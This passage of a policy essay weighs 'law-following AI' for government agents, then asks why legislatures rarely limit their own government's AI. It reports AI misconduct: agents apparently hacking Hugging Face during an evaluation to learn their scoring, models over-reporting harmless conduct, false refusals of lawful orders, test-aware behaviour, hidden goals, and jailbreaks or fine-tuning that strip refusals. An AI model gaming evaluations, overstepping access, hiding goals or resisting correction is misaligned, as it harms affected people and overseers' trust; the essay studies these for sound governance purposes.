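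They have in mind future agents that could do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. An agency might use such agents to decide on benefits, start prosecutions or fly drones.

### Obedience, ethics, law and reporting

A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Otherwise it does what its user wants. For example, if an American tax official told it to search a rival candidate's tax returns for something embarrassing, it would refuse because the search would be a crime.

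An agent that merely obeys orders would run the unlawful search. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user. A henchman may obey many laws, but only to keep its user out of trouble, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A law-following agent would refuse to run the search even if nobody could find out.

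An agent that follows moral rules chosen by its developer would probably refuse too, but it might also refuse a lawful audit that was unfair under those rules. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its pictures more varied. They argue that laws passed by elected representatives are more legitimate than a company's values, and that courts can settle disputes about what the laws mean. This argument is convincing in a democracy, but in a dictatorship a law-following AI would apply whatever laws the dictator had enacted.

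An agent could also report the tax official, but law-following AI only has to refuse. The official could then run the search himself, and nobody else would know he had asked.

The case for law-following AI is strongest in government because officials are hard to sue or prosecute afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose his eyesight without a daily dose of medicine. The warden punishes him for being rude to a guard by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the note, he may have nobody to sue, because the software is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

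A legislature could fix part of this by making the state liable, but money would not restore the man's sight. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore also place legal duties on the AI agents themselves, without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for this kind of status in Spanish law.

### Which laws, and how certain?

In *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea, O'Keefe made clear that he did not want AI to follow every law. The 2025 article gives priority to the constitution, the core of criminal law and basic rules about injuring others. That list is too short for a benefits agency. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because it averaged people's income without a proper basis in social security law, and an agent that checked only for crimes and constitutional violations might have sent every debt letter. A public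 body's AI should also have to check the statute that gives the body its powers.

The law is often uncertain, so the designer must decide how much legal risk the system may take. Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance that a court would find a search illegal. It would refuse if its limit were 10% but go ahead if its limit were 50%. A low limit makes sense for an arrest or a drone strike, which nobody can undo, and a higher one for a letter asking a taxpayer for documents.

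O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could judge whether an order is lawful by predicting how a court would rule. American federal judges do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or getting a presidential pardon, because none of these makes an act lawful. The method works badly for secret programmes and military orders, since many of the laws that bind the executive never come before a court.

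### Refusing, asking and overriding

Even an accurate system would refuse many lawful requests. Suppose an agency makes a million requests a year, of which one in 1,000 is unlawful. If the system refuses 95% of the unlawful requests and 1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse 950 unlawful requests and 9,990 lawful ones, and comply with the other 50 unlawful ones.

An agency using such a system needs a quick way to correct mistaken refusals. The system could refuse plainly illegal orders outright and ask a government lawyer about doubtful ones. Asking a lawyer about every legal question would be too slow, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

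The person who gave an order should not be able to override an AI system's refusal to carry it out, because the refusal would then be only advice. But if nobody could override it, a mistaken refusal could leave a family without benefits or a ship without defences. A reasonable compromise is to require a second official, from outside the chain of command, to approve the order in writing and send a copy to an inspector general. That would bring back a human who could refuse, and who might later be prosecuted for approving an unlawful order.

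Alerting outsiders is riskier than refusing an order, because an AI system may misunderstand what it sees. In 2025 Anthropic tested 14 models with an automated tool called Petri and found that some tried to report harmless conduct, such as a company putting clean water into the sea. A law could limit reports to specified events and recipients, so that the model would not have to decide when to contact a journalist.

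### Three orders

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. A law-following agent would refuse because the order is clearly illegal: it is an order to commit murder. The president might be immune from prosecution under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States*, although lawyers dispute this. The order would still be unlawful, but an AI agent loyal only to her would lose its main reason to refuse, which is to protect her from prosecution.

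The president might still succeed by splitting the order between AI agents. One agent could list the senator's travel plans, as if to protect him, while another looked for weaknesses in his car's software. Either task could be legitimate security work. An agent could recognise the plot only if it saw both tasks, and secret agencies deliberately keep tasks apart.

An order is much harder to judge when it rests on a contested legal opinion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised warrantless surveillance of some Americans' international communications. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions generally bind the executive, advised that this was lawful. In 2004 the office's new head concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis, and the acting attorney general refused to approve it. Bush continued the programme at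 first, but changed it after senior officials threatened to resign.

A law-following AI running this programme in 2003 might have done any of three things:

- If its designers had told it to accept the office's opinions, it would have continued the surveillance, and the president's lawyers could have authorised almost anything.
- If it had relied on its own reading of the law, it might have stopped, but software would then have overruled the officials responsible for interpreting the law.
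- If it had predicted a court's ruling, it would have had little to go on, because the programme was secret and no court had ruled on it.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute that made the executive's AI reject the president's interpretation of the law would intrude on his constitutional authority. A related question, raised in Lawfare, is whether the Office of Legal Counsel needs reform to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. If an AI system is ordered to surveil citizens secretly, the best design would probably have it treat the office's opinion as evidence that the order is lawful, but wait for a judge's approval before acting.

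A law-following AI would carry out an order aimed at political opponents if the order appeared lawful. Suppose an official picks three cities because many of the opposition's donors live there, and asks the AI to check every mortgage application in them for fraud. The AI should refuse if he admits his motive, because the constitution forbids choosing whom to prosecute based on their political beliefs. If he doesn't admit it, the order looks like an ordinary fraud investigation that uses lawfully held records.

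O'Keefe concedes in his 2026 article that the law will always have gaps and that an AI that exploits them is still following the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to maximize profit legally would find loopholes that people might never notice. A government could likewise tell an AI to find every lawful way to make trouble for a newspaper.

This is the main reason O'Keefe also wants Congress to approve high-risk systems before agencies use them. Congress could, for example, forbid mortgage searches that start with particular cities, or require the agency to choose cities at random.

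### What current models do

No published experiment seems to have tested whether current models refuse unlawful orders from government officials. A good one would give the model realistic agency documents, mix lawful and unlawful orders, and measure whether an official's rank or a legal opinion changed its answer. The existing evidence comes from tests that only partly resemble this.

*AgentHarm*, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2025, tested models on 110 harmful tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that required several steps with software tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the requests, GPT-4o about 49% and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. Adding a standard text designed to defeat safety training cut GPT-4o's refusals to about 14%. The models are old and the users were not officials, but the range shows that refusal depended heavily on the developer. In the die-roll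 experiments by Köbis and colleagues, which also used older models, prohibitions worked best when they named the specific task. General advice to obey the law may therefore be less effective than a specific rule, such as one against searching tax returns without authority.

Newer models can break the law without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. A law-following AI would have had to do the task lawfully or give up.

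Lack of legal knowledge is becoming a less plausible excuse for AI systems that follow unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These exams measure whether a model can recognise an illegal act, but they don't test whether it will refuse to commit one.

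### What developers promise

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks it to. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have traditionally needed to take power. For now, it also tells Claude not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

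These rules go beyond law-following AI because Claude is meant to consider whether a use of power is fair, open and accountable, as well as legal. They might help with the mortgage searches if Claude noticed the political pattern. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The company does not name Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot tell how far the rules apply to that model.

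OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance in all deployments, which should include those by governments. It also tells the models to comply with applicable laws. But it does not define mass surveillance, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows all lawful uses. OpenAI can also rewrite the Model Spec, and the document does not prove that a model behaves as OpenAI intends.

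### How outsiders could check

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI agents should be proven to obey the law before they receive government power. An auditor outside the executive branch, such as the US Government Accountability Office, could run or supervise the tests.

If a model refuses all 300 unlawful orders in a test, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 1% of similar orders (0.99^300 is about 0.05). Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 orders, all refused. These results hold only if the developer has not seen the test orders and they resemble real ones. The auditor should also include lawful orders to count mistaken refusals, and send the same request from different kinds of people to see whether the model treats them differently. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop report that a model might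 learn to refuse men more often than women, because men commit more violent crime.

A model can also pass a test without being reliable. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement but miss its purpose. A model that recognised a test might refuse unlawful orders during it and obey them afterwards, so the auditor would also need to examine how the model behaves in use.

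To make sure the agency runs the model that passed, the auditor could take a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The agency's instructions and tools would need fingerprints too, since they can change the model's behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could require the government to run its AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. This requirement would be hard to get around, but whoever controlled the certificates could also shut down lawful systems.

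An agency should log each order given to its AI system, who gave it, what legal authority that person claimed and how the system responded. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not under what legal authority. To help auditors detect tampering, each log entry would contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, and the agency would send the latest fingerprint to a court or the GAO every hour. If an official later deleted an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. This method cannot reveal an order that the system never logged, so an auditor would also have to compare the log with the system's use of computers and databases.

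Ordinary tests may miss a model that is secretly loyal to one person, because it may behave normally until it sees a particular name or phrase. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An auditor would therefore need similar access to the model and to the developer's training records. Even with that access, proving that a model has no hidden goal is much harder than finding one planted for an exercise.

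**Reports to the legislature.** Legal scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether government AI could automatically alert Congress to abuses, answer its subpoenas and comply with court orders. Reporting every refusal would overwhelm the committee's staff, and with the error rates used above, more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. It would be more useful to report each time an official overrode a refusal, replaced the model or switched off the log. Staff with security clearances could then ask for details. The executive might object that its deliberations are confidential, so the statute should list exactly what the report contains.

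### Objections and replies

O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that having to prove AI systems obey the law would slow the government's adoption of AI. They reply that careful rules could limit the delay, but they have not yet written those rules. They are also sceptical of banning AI agents from government altogether, partly because officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise private systems that no human can follow. A sensible start would be to require proof only for AI systems used by police, prosecutors, intelligence agencies, prisons and the armed forces.

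Some people will object to machines interpreting the law, because a single model could repeat the same mistake in every office. A judge who changed the model's interpretation would also gain enormous power, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on how American courts supervise expert agencies. Judges may not understand the science behind a decision, but they can require the agency to give its true reasons and reject excuses it invented later. An AI could likewise be required to record its reasons. But a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, so these records are less useful unless researchers can check them against the model's internal workings. It helps that a refusal, unlike a search or an arrest, usually leaves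 things as they were until a court can decide.

Adversaries could exploit refusals in war. An enemy who knew that a targeting system would not attack schools could feed it false reports of children at a missile site. A human officer might believe the same report, but an enemy with a stolen copy of the model could test thousands of false reports on it until one worked. Commanders could keep the power to decide on an attack themselves, with each decision logged under their names. That would protect soldiers better than removing the system's limits, but it would be too slow against an incoming missile, so purely defensive systems may need different rules.

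The government could also retrain the model to obey. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5's refusals by training it further on just ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A government could do the same in secret with its own copy of a model, or start with an open-weight model. Law-following training therefore does little against a determined government unless a statute forbids such changes and an outsider checks for them by comparing the model's fingerprints. Retraining requires technical staff, who could refuse or tell an inspector, but two or three might be enough.

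Finally, defenders of AI refusals usually distinguish refusing to act from resisting human control, because an AI that disobeys officials may seem like a step towards losing that control. A law-following AI could refuse to search the tax returns but still let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Anthropic takes this approach with Claude, which may refuse as a conscientious objector but may not use deception or sabotage to avoid correction.

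Designing a model to refuse unlawful orders but never resist retraining addresses much of the worry about control, but leaves the model unable to protect its limits from a government that wants to remove them. A model that resisted retraining could be dangerous if it had misunderstood the law, so it is safer to let people retrain the model and make it illegal for the executive to do so without outside approval. This protection depends on courts and legislators who are willing to enforce that law.

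## Why legislatures seldom restrict their own government's AI

Legislators have seldom been willing to restrict their own government's use of AI. Congress has required civilian agencies to list their AI uses but has left the executive to set most of the limits on those uses. Even after a scandal, legislatures usually take years to restrict a government power.

### Party loyalty

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, expected members of Congress to resist a president who took too much power, because they would want to protect their own. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that parties largely ended this rivalry, because members of the president's party usually gain more from his success than from defending Congress. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a single party has controlled the government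 more often than not since 1832. Courts don't make up for Congress's lack of resistance, because they tend to defer to a president even when Congress has only quietly accepted his actions.

The votes on Trump's border-wall emergency in 2019 are evidence for this argument. Trump declared the emergency to spend more on the wall than Congress had approved, yet only 13 of the 195 House Republicans who voted supported ending it.

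Voters also judge surveillance partly by who is in charge. In 2006, when George W. Bush was president, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found the NSA's surveillance acceptable, according to polls compared by the Pew Research Center. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats did. The polls asked about different programmes, but that probably doesn't explain why Democrats became more accepting than Republicans.

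Party loyalty has limits, though. Gregory Elinson argues that because members of the same party disagree, party control alone doesn't predict how Congress will treat a president. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted rules on military AI drafted by Democrats in June 2026. Pieter Omtzigt, one of the two Dutch members of parliament who exposed the childcare benefits scandal, belonged to a governing party.

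### The veto, China and secrecy

A president can veto limits on his own agencies' use of AI, and he has more reason to veto these than most bills because they would apply to him first. He can also make a law seem unnecessary by issuing rules himself. MacCleery argues that the Biden administration did this with AI. It chose executive action because Congress was gridlocked, but this took time that could have gone into legislation and gave Congress an excuse to do nothing. The next administration then replaced the rules.

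Opponents of limits on government AI also cite rivalry with China. MacCleery calls this a "perpetual excuse", which is unfair to people who worry about falling behind in weapons or intelligence. But the rivalry is a weak reason to leave AI unregulated in a benefits office or a city police force. It also doesn't stop Congress from legislating on AI. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, though these would apply to companies that sell to China, not to American agencies.

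Secrecy makes it hard for legislators to know what to restrict, and stops those who do know from building public support. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't tell them what the interpretation was, and the public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

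Agencies may also ignore questions about less secret programmes. Representative Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, says that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) left ten of her inquiries unanswered, according to Biometric Update's *US House Democrats seek records from 12 DHS surveillance vendors*. As a member of the minority party, she could not issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Levinson and Pildes propose giving the minority party such powers when one party controls both the legislature and the presidency. The majority would have to agree to this, and it would have the same reasons to refuse as it has to avoid challenging its own president.

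### Suppliers and committees

Companies that sell AI to the government may lose business if a legislature restricts its use. In February 2026 DHS made an agreement with Palantir worth $1 billion over five years, according to Miller's *House Dems demand clarity on Homeland Security tech contracts*. Hoodline's *Palantir Hires Ex-Senator Jon Tester as Democrats Prepare Scrutiny Push* reports that the company has since hired Tester, a former Democratic senator.

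The technology industry also spends heavily on politics. Legum (2026), in *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?*, estimates that its billionaires spent more than $800 million on the midterm elections, largely to support Republicans. The Republicans lost despite this spending, but Legum doubts that Democratic leaders will confront the industry, because it funds them too. However, much of the industry's known lobbying concerns rules for companies rather than governments. MacCleery's main example is Colorado, where more than 150 lobbyists reportedly worked to weaken a law on algorithmic discrimination.

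Technology companies have sometimes lobbied for limits on government power. After Snowden's leaks, Google, Apple, Microsoft and others supported surveillance reform, partly because foreign customers had stopped trusting them. These companies earned far more from the public than from intelligence agencies. A company that depends on police and immigration contracts has an incentive to oppose such limits.

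Congress also divides responsibility for government AI among many committees, with different ones overseeing the IRS, the Pentagon, DHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs. A single committee on AI could compare these agencies, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one in November to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of him. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

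### What voters care about

AI mattered in the 2026 midterms, but there is little sign that voters were thinking about how the government uses it. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reports. The question covered both, so the answers don't show how many voters cared about the government's use of AI in surveillance or benefits. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

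When pollsters ask about particular government uses of AI, many people approve. In a Pew survey of June 2025, about 70% of Americans thought AI should play at least a small part in looking for benefit fraud, and about 60% said the same about identifying criminal suspects. Supporters may still want limits, such as having a caseworker check the results, but a legislator who proposes banning such a tool cannot count on public support.

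Legislators have more to gain from opposing data centres than from restricting how agencies use AI. People who live near a data centre can see it and may blame it for their electricity bills. But a family whose benefits stop may never learn that software was involved, and immigrants whom an AI system flags for deportation usually cannot vote.

### Limits as insurance

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg studied the similar puzzle of why politicians create courts that can overrule them. *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg, 2002) argues that a strong court is a form of insurance. Politicians who expect to lose power want somewhere to challenge the government that replaces them, while those who expect to stay in power want as few limits as possible.

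He tested the theory on 18 countries and found that courts tended to be more powerful and independent where politics was divided or deadlocked when the courts were designed. The sample is small, but other evidence supports the theory. Argentina's governing Peronists wrote judicial reforms into the constitution but carried them out only when they expected to lose power, according to *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*. *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2009) finds that constitutional courts have become a real constraint on government in South Korea and two other countries. The South Korean court, which removed President Yoon, dates from the 1987 constitution, written when no party could be sure of winning the next presidential election.

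The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose a party has probability *q* of keeping office. It gains *G* if it can use AI without limits while in office, and loses *L* if its rivals can do so instead. Limits that bind whoever wins will cost the party *qG* on average and save it (1 − *q*)*L*. It should therefore favour them if:

(1 − *q*)*L* > *qG*

If the party fears its rivals' use of AI twice as much as it values its own, *L* = 2*G*. Its decision then depends on its chance of keeping office:

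| Chance of keeping office | Average loss avoided | Average gain given up | Favours limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0*G* | 0.5*G* | Yes |
| 60% | 0.8*G* | 0.6*G* | Yes |
| 70% | 0.6*G* | 0.7*G* | No |
| 90% | 0.2*G* | 0.9*G* | No |

The party stops supporting limits once its chance of keeping office rises above two-thirds. When different parties control Congress and the presidency, both usually have to agree to the limits. If both have *L* = 2*G*, they will agree only while each has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning. Limits are therefore easiest to pass when the next election looks close.

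The calculation assumes that the limits will still apply when the rivals take over. Ginsburg points out that a constitution is hard to amend, but a new majority can repeal an ordinary law, and a president can ignore it. If the limits have only a 70% chance of surviving, a party with a 60% chance of keeping office saves 0.56*G* instead of 0.8*G*. That is less than the 0.6*G* it gives up, so it no longer wants the limits. Parties have more reason to agree to limits that their rivals would find hard to remove.

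The theory may also fail where democracy is weak. *Judges and Politicians* argues that in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, political competition makes courts less independent, because weak leaders need obedient judges more than strong leaders do. A weak leader might likewise want unrestricted surveillance most when he is most likely to lose power.

### When AI helps a party stay in power

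A government can lose its reason to accept limits on its use of AI if an AI system helps it stay in office. Suppose a governing party with a 60% chance of winning the next election gets a system that identifies opposition organisers, so that officials can harass them with tax audits. If this raises the party's chance to 70%, it no longer wants limits, as the table shows.

A smaller advantage could be enough, because winning is valuable in itself. Suppose holding office is worth 3*G* to the party, apart from anything it gains by using AI there. If the system raises the party's chance of winning from 60% to 65%, that increase is worth 0.15*G*. The party also gains an average of 0.65*G* from using AI without limits and loses an average of 0.7*G* from its rivals doing the same. Its net gain is 0.1*G*, so it will oppose limits even though its chance of winning is below two-thirds.

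But if the rivals won, they would inherit the same system and might keep the party out of office for many years, which makes *L* larger. A party with a 70% chance of winning would still favour limits if *L* were more than about 2.3 times *G*. At 95%, *L* would have to be more than 19 times *G*. This danger may therefore persuade a party to accept limits while it could still lose, but probably not once it feels safe.

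It is uncertain how much AI could improve a party's chances. The study of Chinese local governments found that facial recognition reduced protest, but those governments did not face competitive elections. In a democracy, voters might also punish a party caught using AI against its opponents. The calculation still gives legislators a reason to act before anyone knows how well such systems work.

### When legislatures did act

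The main American limits on spying began with a newspaper report. In December 1974, four months after Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. It found that the FBI had tried to drive Martin Luther King to suicide and that the NSA had collected copies of millions of telegrams. It also found that presidents of both parties had used the FBI to get information about political opponents, so members of either party had reason to fear the next president.

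In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a judge's approval for much of its surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The Senate passed it 95 to 1. The Inspector General Act of the same year put independent auditors in a dozen agencies.

New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues that Congress's great confrontations with presidents would not have happened if the same party had controlled both branches. This is plausible for the Church inquiry, which a Democratic Senate ran under a Republican president. But Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency when the 1978 laws passed. President Jimmy Carter supported the surveillance act, which also gave the executive clearer legal authority to spy and protected phone companies that obeyed its orders. Divided government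 may therefore help more with exposing abuse than with passing a law against it.

Congress took two years after Snowden's leaks to pass the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In July 2013 the House rejected an attempt to stop funding the programme by 217 votes to 205. In November 2014 a reform bill got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed. But the programme's legal authority was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its supporters could no longer keep it by blocking reform. The 2015 bill passed the House by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32.

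Obama had already agreed to end the bulk collection, and the government's own privacy board had found little use for it. Congress has been more protective of Section 702, which intelligence agencies value much more. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

Cities moved faster on facial recognition. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using it, and more than a dozen others followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. San Francisco's police said they were not using the technology at the time, so they had little to lose. Companies' contracts with a single city were also small compared with Palantir's agreement with DHS.

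Some of these limits didn't last. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in 2022, after murders had risen, it let police use the technology again to investigate violent crimes, under restrictions. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had received automatic alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years despite those restrictions.

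From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature expressly authorised it. The legislature did so a year later, but with conditions: the software had to meet an accuracy standard, police could not use it to track people live, and a match alone could not justify an arrest. The ban may have helped opponents get these conditions, because the police needed a new law to use the software.

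In all of these cases, the government gave up fairly little when the limits passed, so *G* in the calculation was small. The executive got clearer powers in 1978 and gave up a programme of doubtful value in 2015. In San Francisco, it gave up a tool it said it did not use. Scandals helped the limits pass in Washington, but San Francisco acted without one. New Orleans relaxed its ban when rising crime made the technology seem more useful, which made *G* larger.

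A legislature can more easily ban an AI system that an agency has not yet bought than one that its staff use every day. Because agencies use more AI every year, limits on it are becoming harder to pass.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will gain subpoena power when they take over on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the inquiries that lawmakers have promised into ten categories, one of which covers surveillance and immigration enforcement. But in late November, most attention was on Nvidia, whose chief executive had returned to his job with Trump's help after a scandal involving an alleged Chinese intelligence asset.

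Several of the promised inquiries and bills concern the government's own use of AI and surveillance technology:

- Representative Bennie Thompson, who is likely to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, intends to examine whether DHS has watched people because of what they lawfully said. He has told the department to preserve its records.
- Thompson also has a bill on Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers scan people's faces and fingerprints. It would mostly limit the app to identifying people at ports of entry and make DHS destroy the data it has collected on US citizens. He would have to introduce the bill again, and has not said publicly that he will, according to Biometric Update's *US Democrats prepare to scrutinize federal biometric surveillance*.
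- Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats have asked 12 DHS suppliers for their contracts, their rules on personal data and any agreements that keep their work secret.
- House Democrats are preparing to investigate the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Republic's *Democrats Put Tech Giants That Courted Trump at the Top*. Earlier press reports said that the Pentagon had used Claude, so an inquiry might establish which models it used and for what.

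Congress also still has to settle the AI rules in the defence bill and decide whether searches of Section 702 data need a warrant. But most of the AI bills that Crowell & Moring describes would bind companies, for example by banning superintelligence or making firms pay for damage done by AI agents. One exception is Representative-elect Scott Wiener's proposal to revive the US Digital Service so that it can advise agencies on AI, though advice would not stop an agency that wanted to misuse it.

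The new Democratic majorities are too small to enact limits by themselves. Democrats are four votes short of ending debate in the Senate, and would need another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Biometric Update notes that even if Congress refuses new money, the billions of dollars that earlier Congresses approved could keep some of the surveillance systems running for years.

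Congress can open inquiries without the president's signature, but he can resist them. In November the White House counsel accused Representative Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, of "abusive and capricious threats" over his demands to preserve documents, according to The Week's *Who will Democrats investigate in the new Congress?*. If officials defy a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute them, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue, but a lawsuit may take longer than the two years before the next congressional election.

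National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* therefore expects investigators to turn to companies, which have more to lose by refusing. This could work well, since a supplier's contracts and emails may show what an agency asked for. But an inquiry into the government's conduct could mostly embarrass its suppliers, which might lead to more rules for companies and none for agencies.

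The insurance theory suggests a possible compromise, in which limits would take effect on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. Democrats have a strong reason to want limits now, because a Republican controls the executive until then, but Trump would probably veto them for the same reason. Delayed limits would not restrict him while in office. They would bind the next president, and neither party yet knows who that will be, so Republicans who expect to lose in 2028 should want them too.

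The bargain would protect nobody for two years, and Democrats may lose interest if they become confident of winning the presidency. For example, if they thought they had a 70% chance of winning and *L* was 2*G*, they would do better to wait and use AI without limits themselves. The bargain is therefore more likely early in the new Congress than just before the election.

### What the states are doing

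Some states have limited their own agencies' use of AI. Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess whether they might discriminate unlawfully. New York passed a law on state agencies' automated decisions in December 2024. Such laws mostly help people find out what agencies are doing.

Montana and Texas went further in 2025 by banning some uses. Montana restricted government use of AI to watch public places and required human review of certain AI recommendations that affect people's rights. A separate Montana law limits officials' ability to buy people's electronic data instead of getting a warrant. Texas banned government "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them worse as a result. It also restricted the use of AI to identify people from images on the internet without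 their consent.

The insurance theory does not explain these laws well, because Republicans controlled both states and had little reason to expect to lose power. Distrust of government among Republican voters may be a better explanation. The bans may also have been easy to accept, since a state agency gives up little by promising not to build a social scoring system. Montana's rule on buying data is more impressive, because many police forces and federal agencies buy such data.

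More states may act in 2027. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments in November, and many candidates had promised to deal with digital surveillance, Lau and colleagues report. A party that has just won full control of a state has less need of insurance against losing power, so whether it keeps these promises will be a good test of its willingness to limit agencies it now runs.
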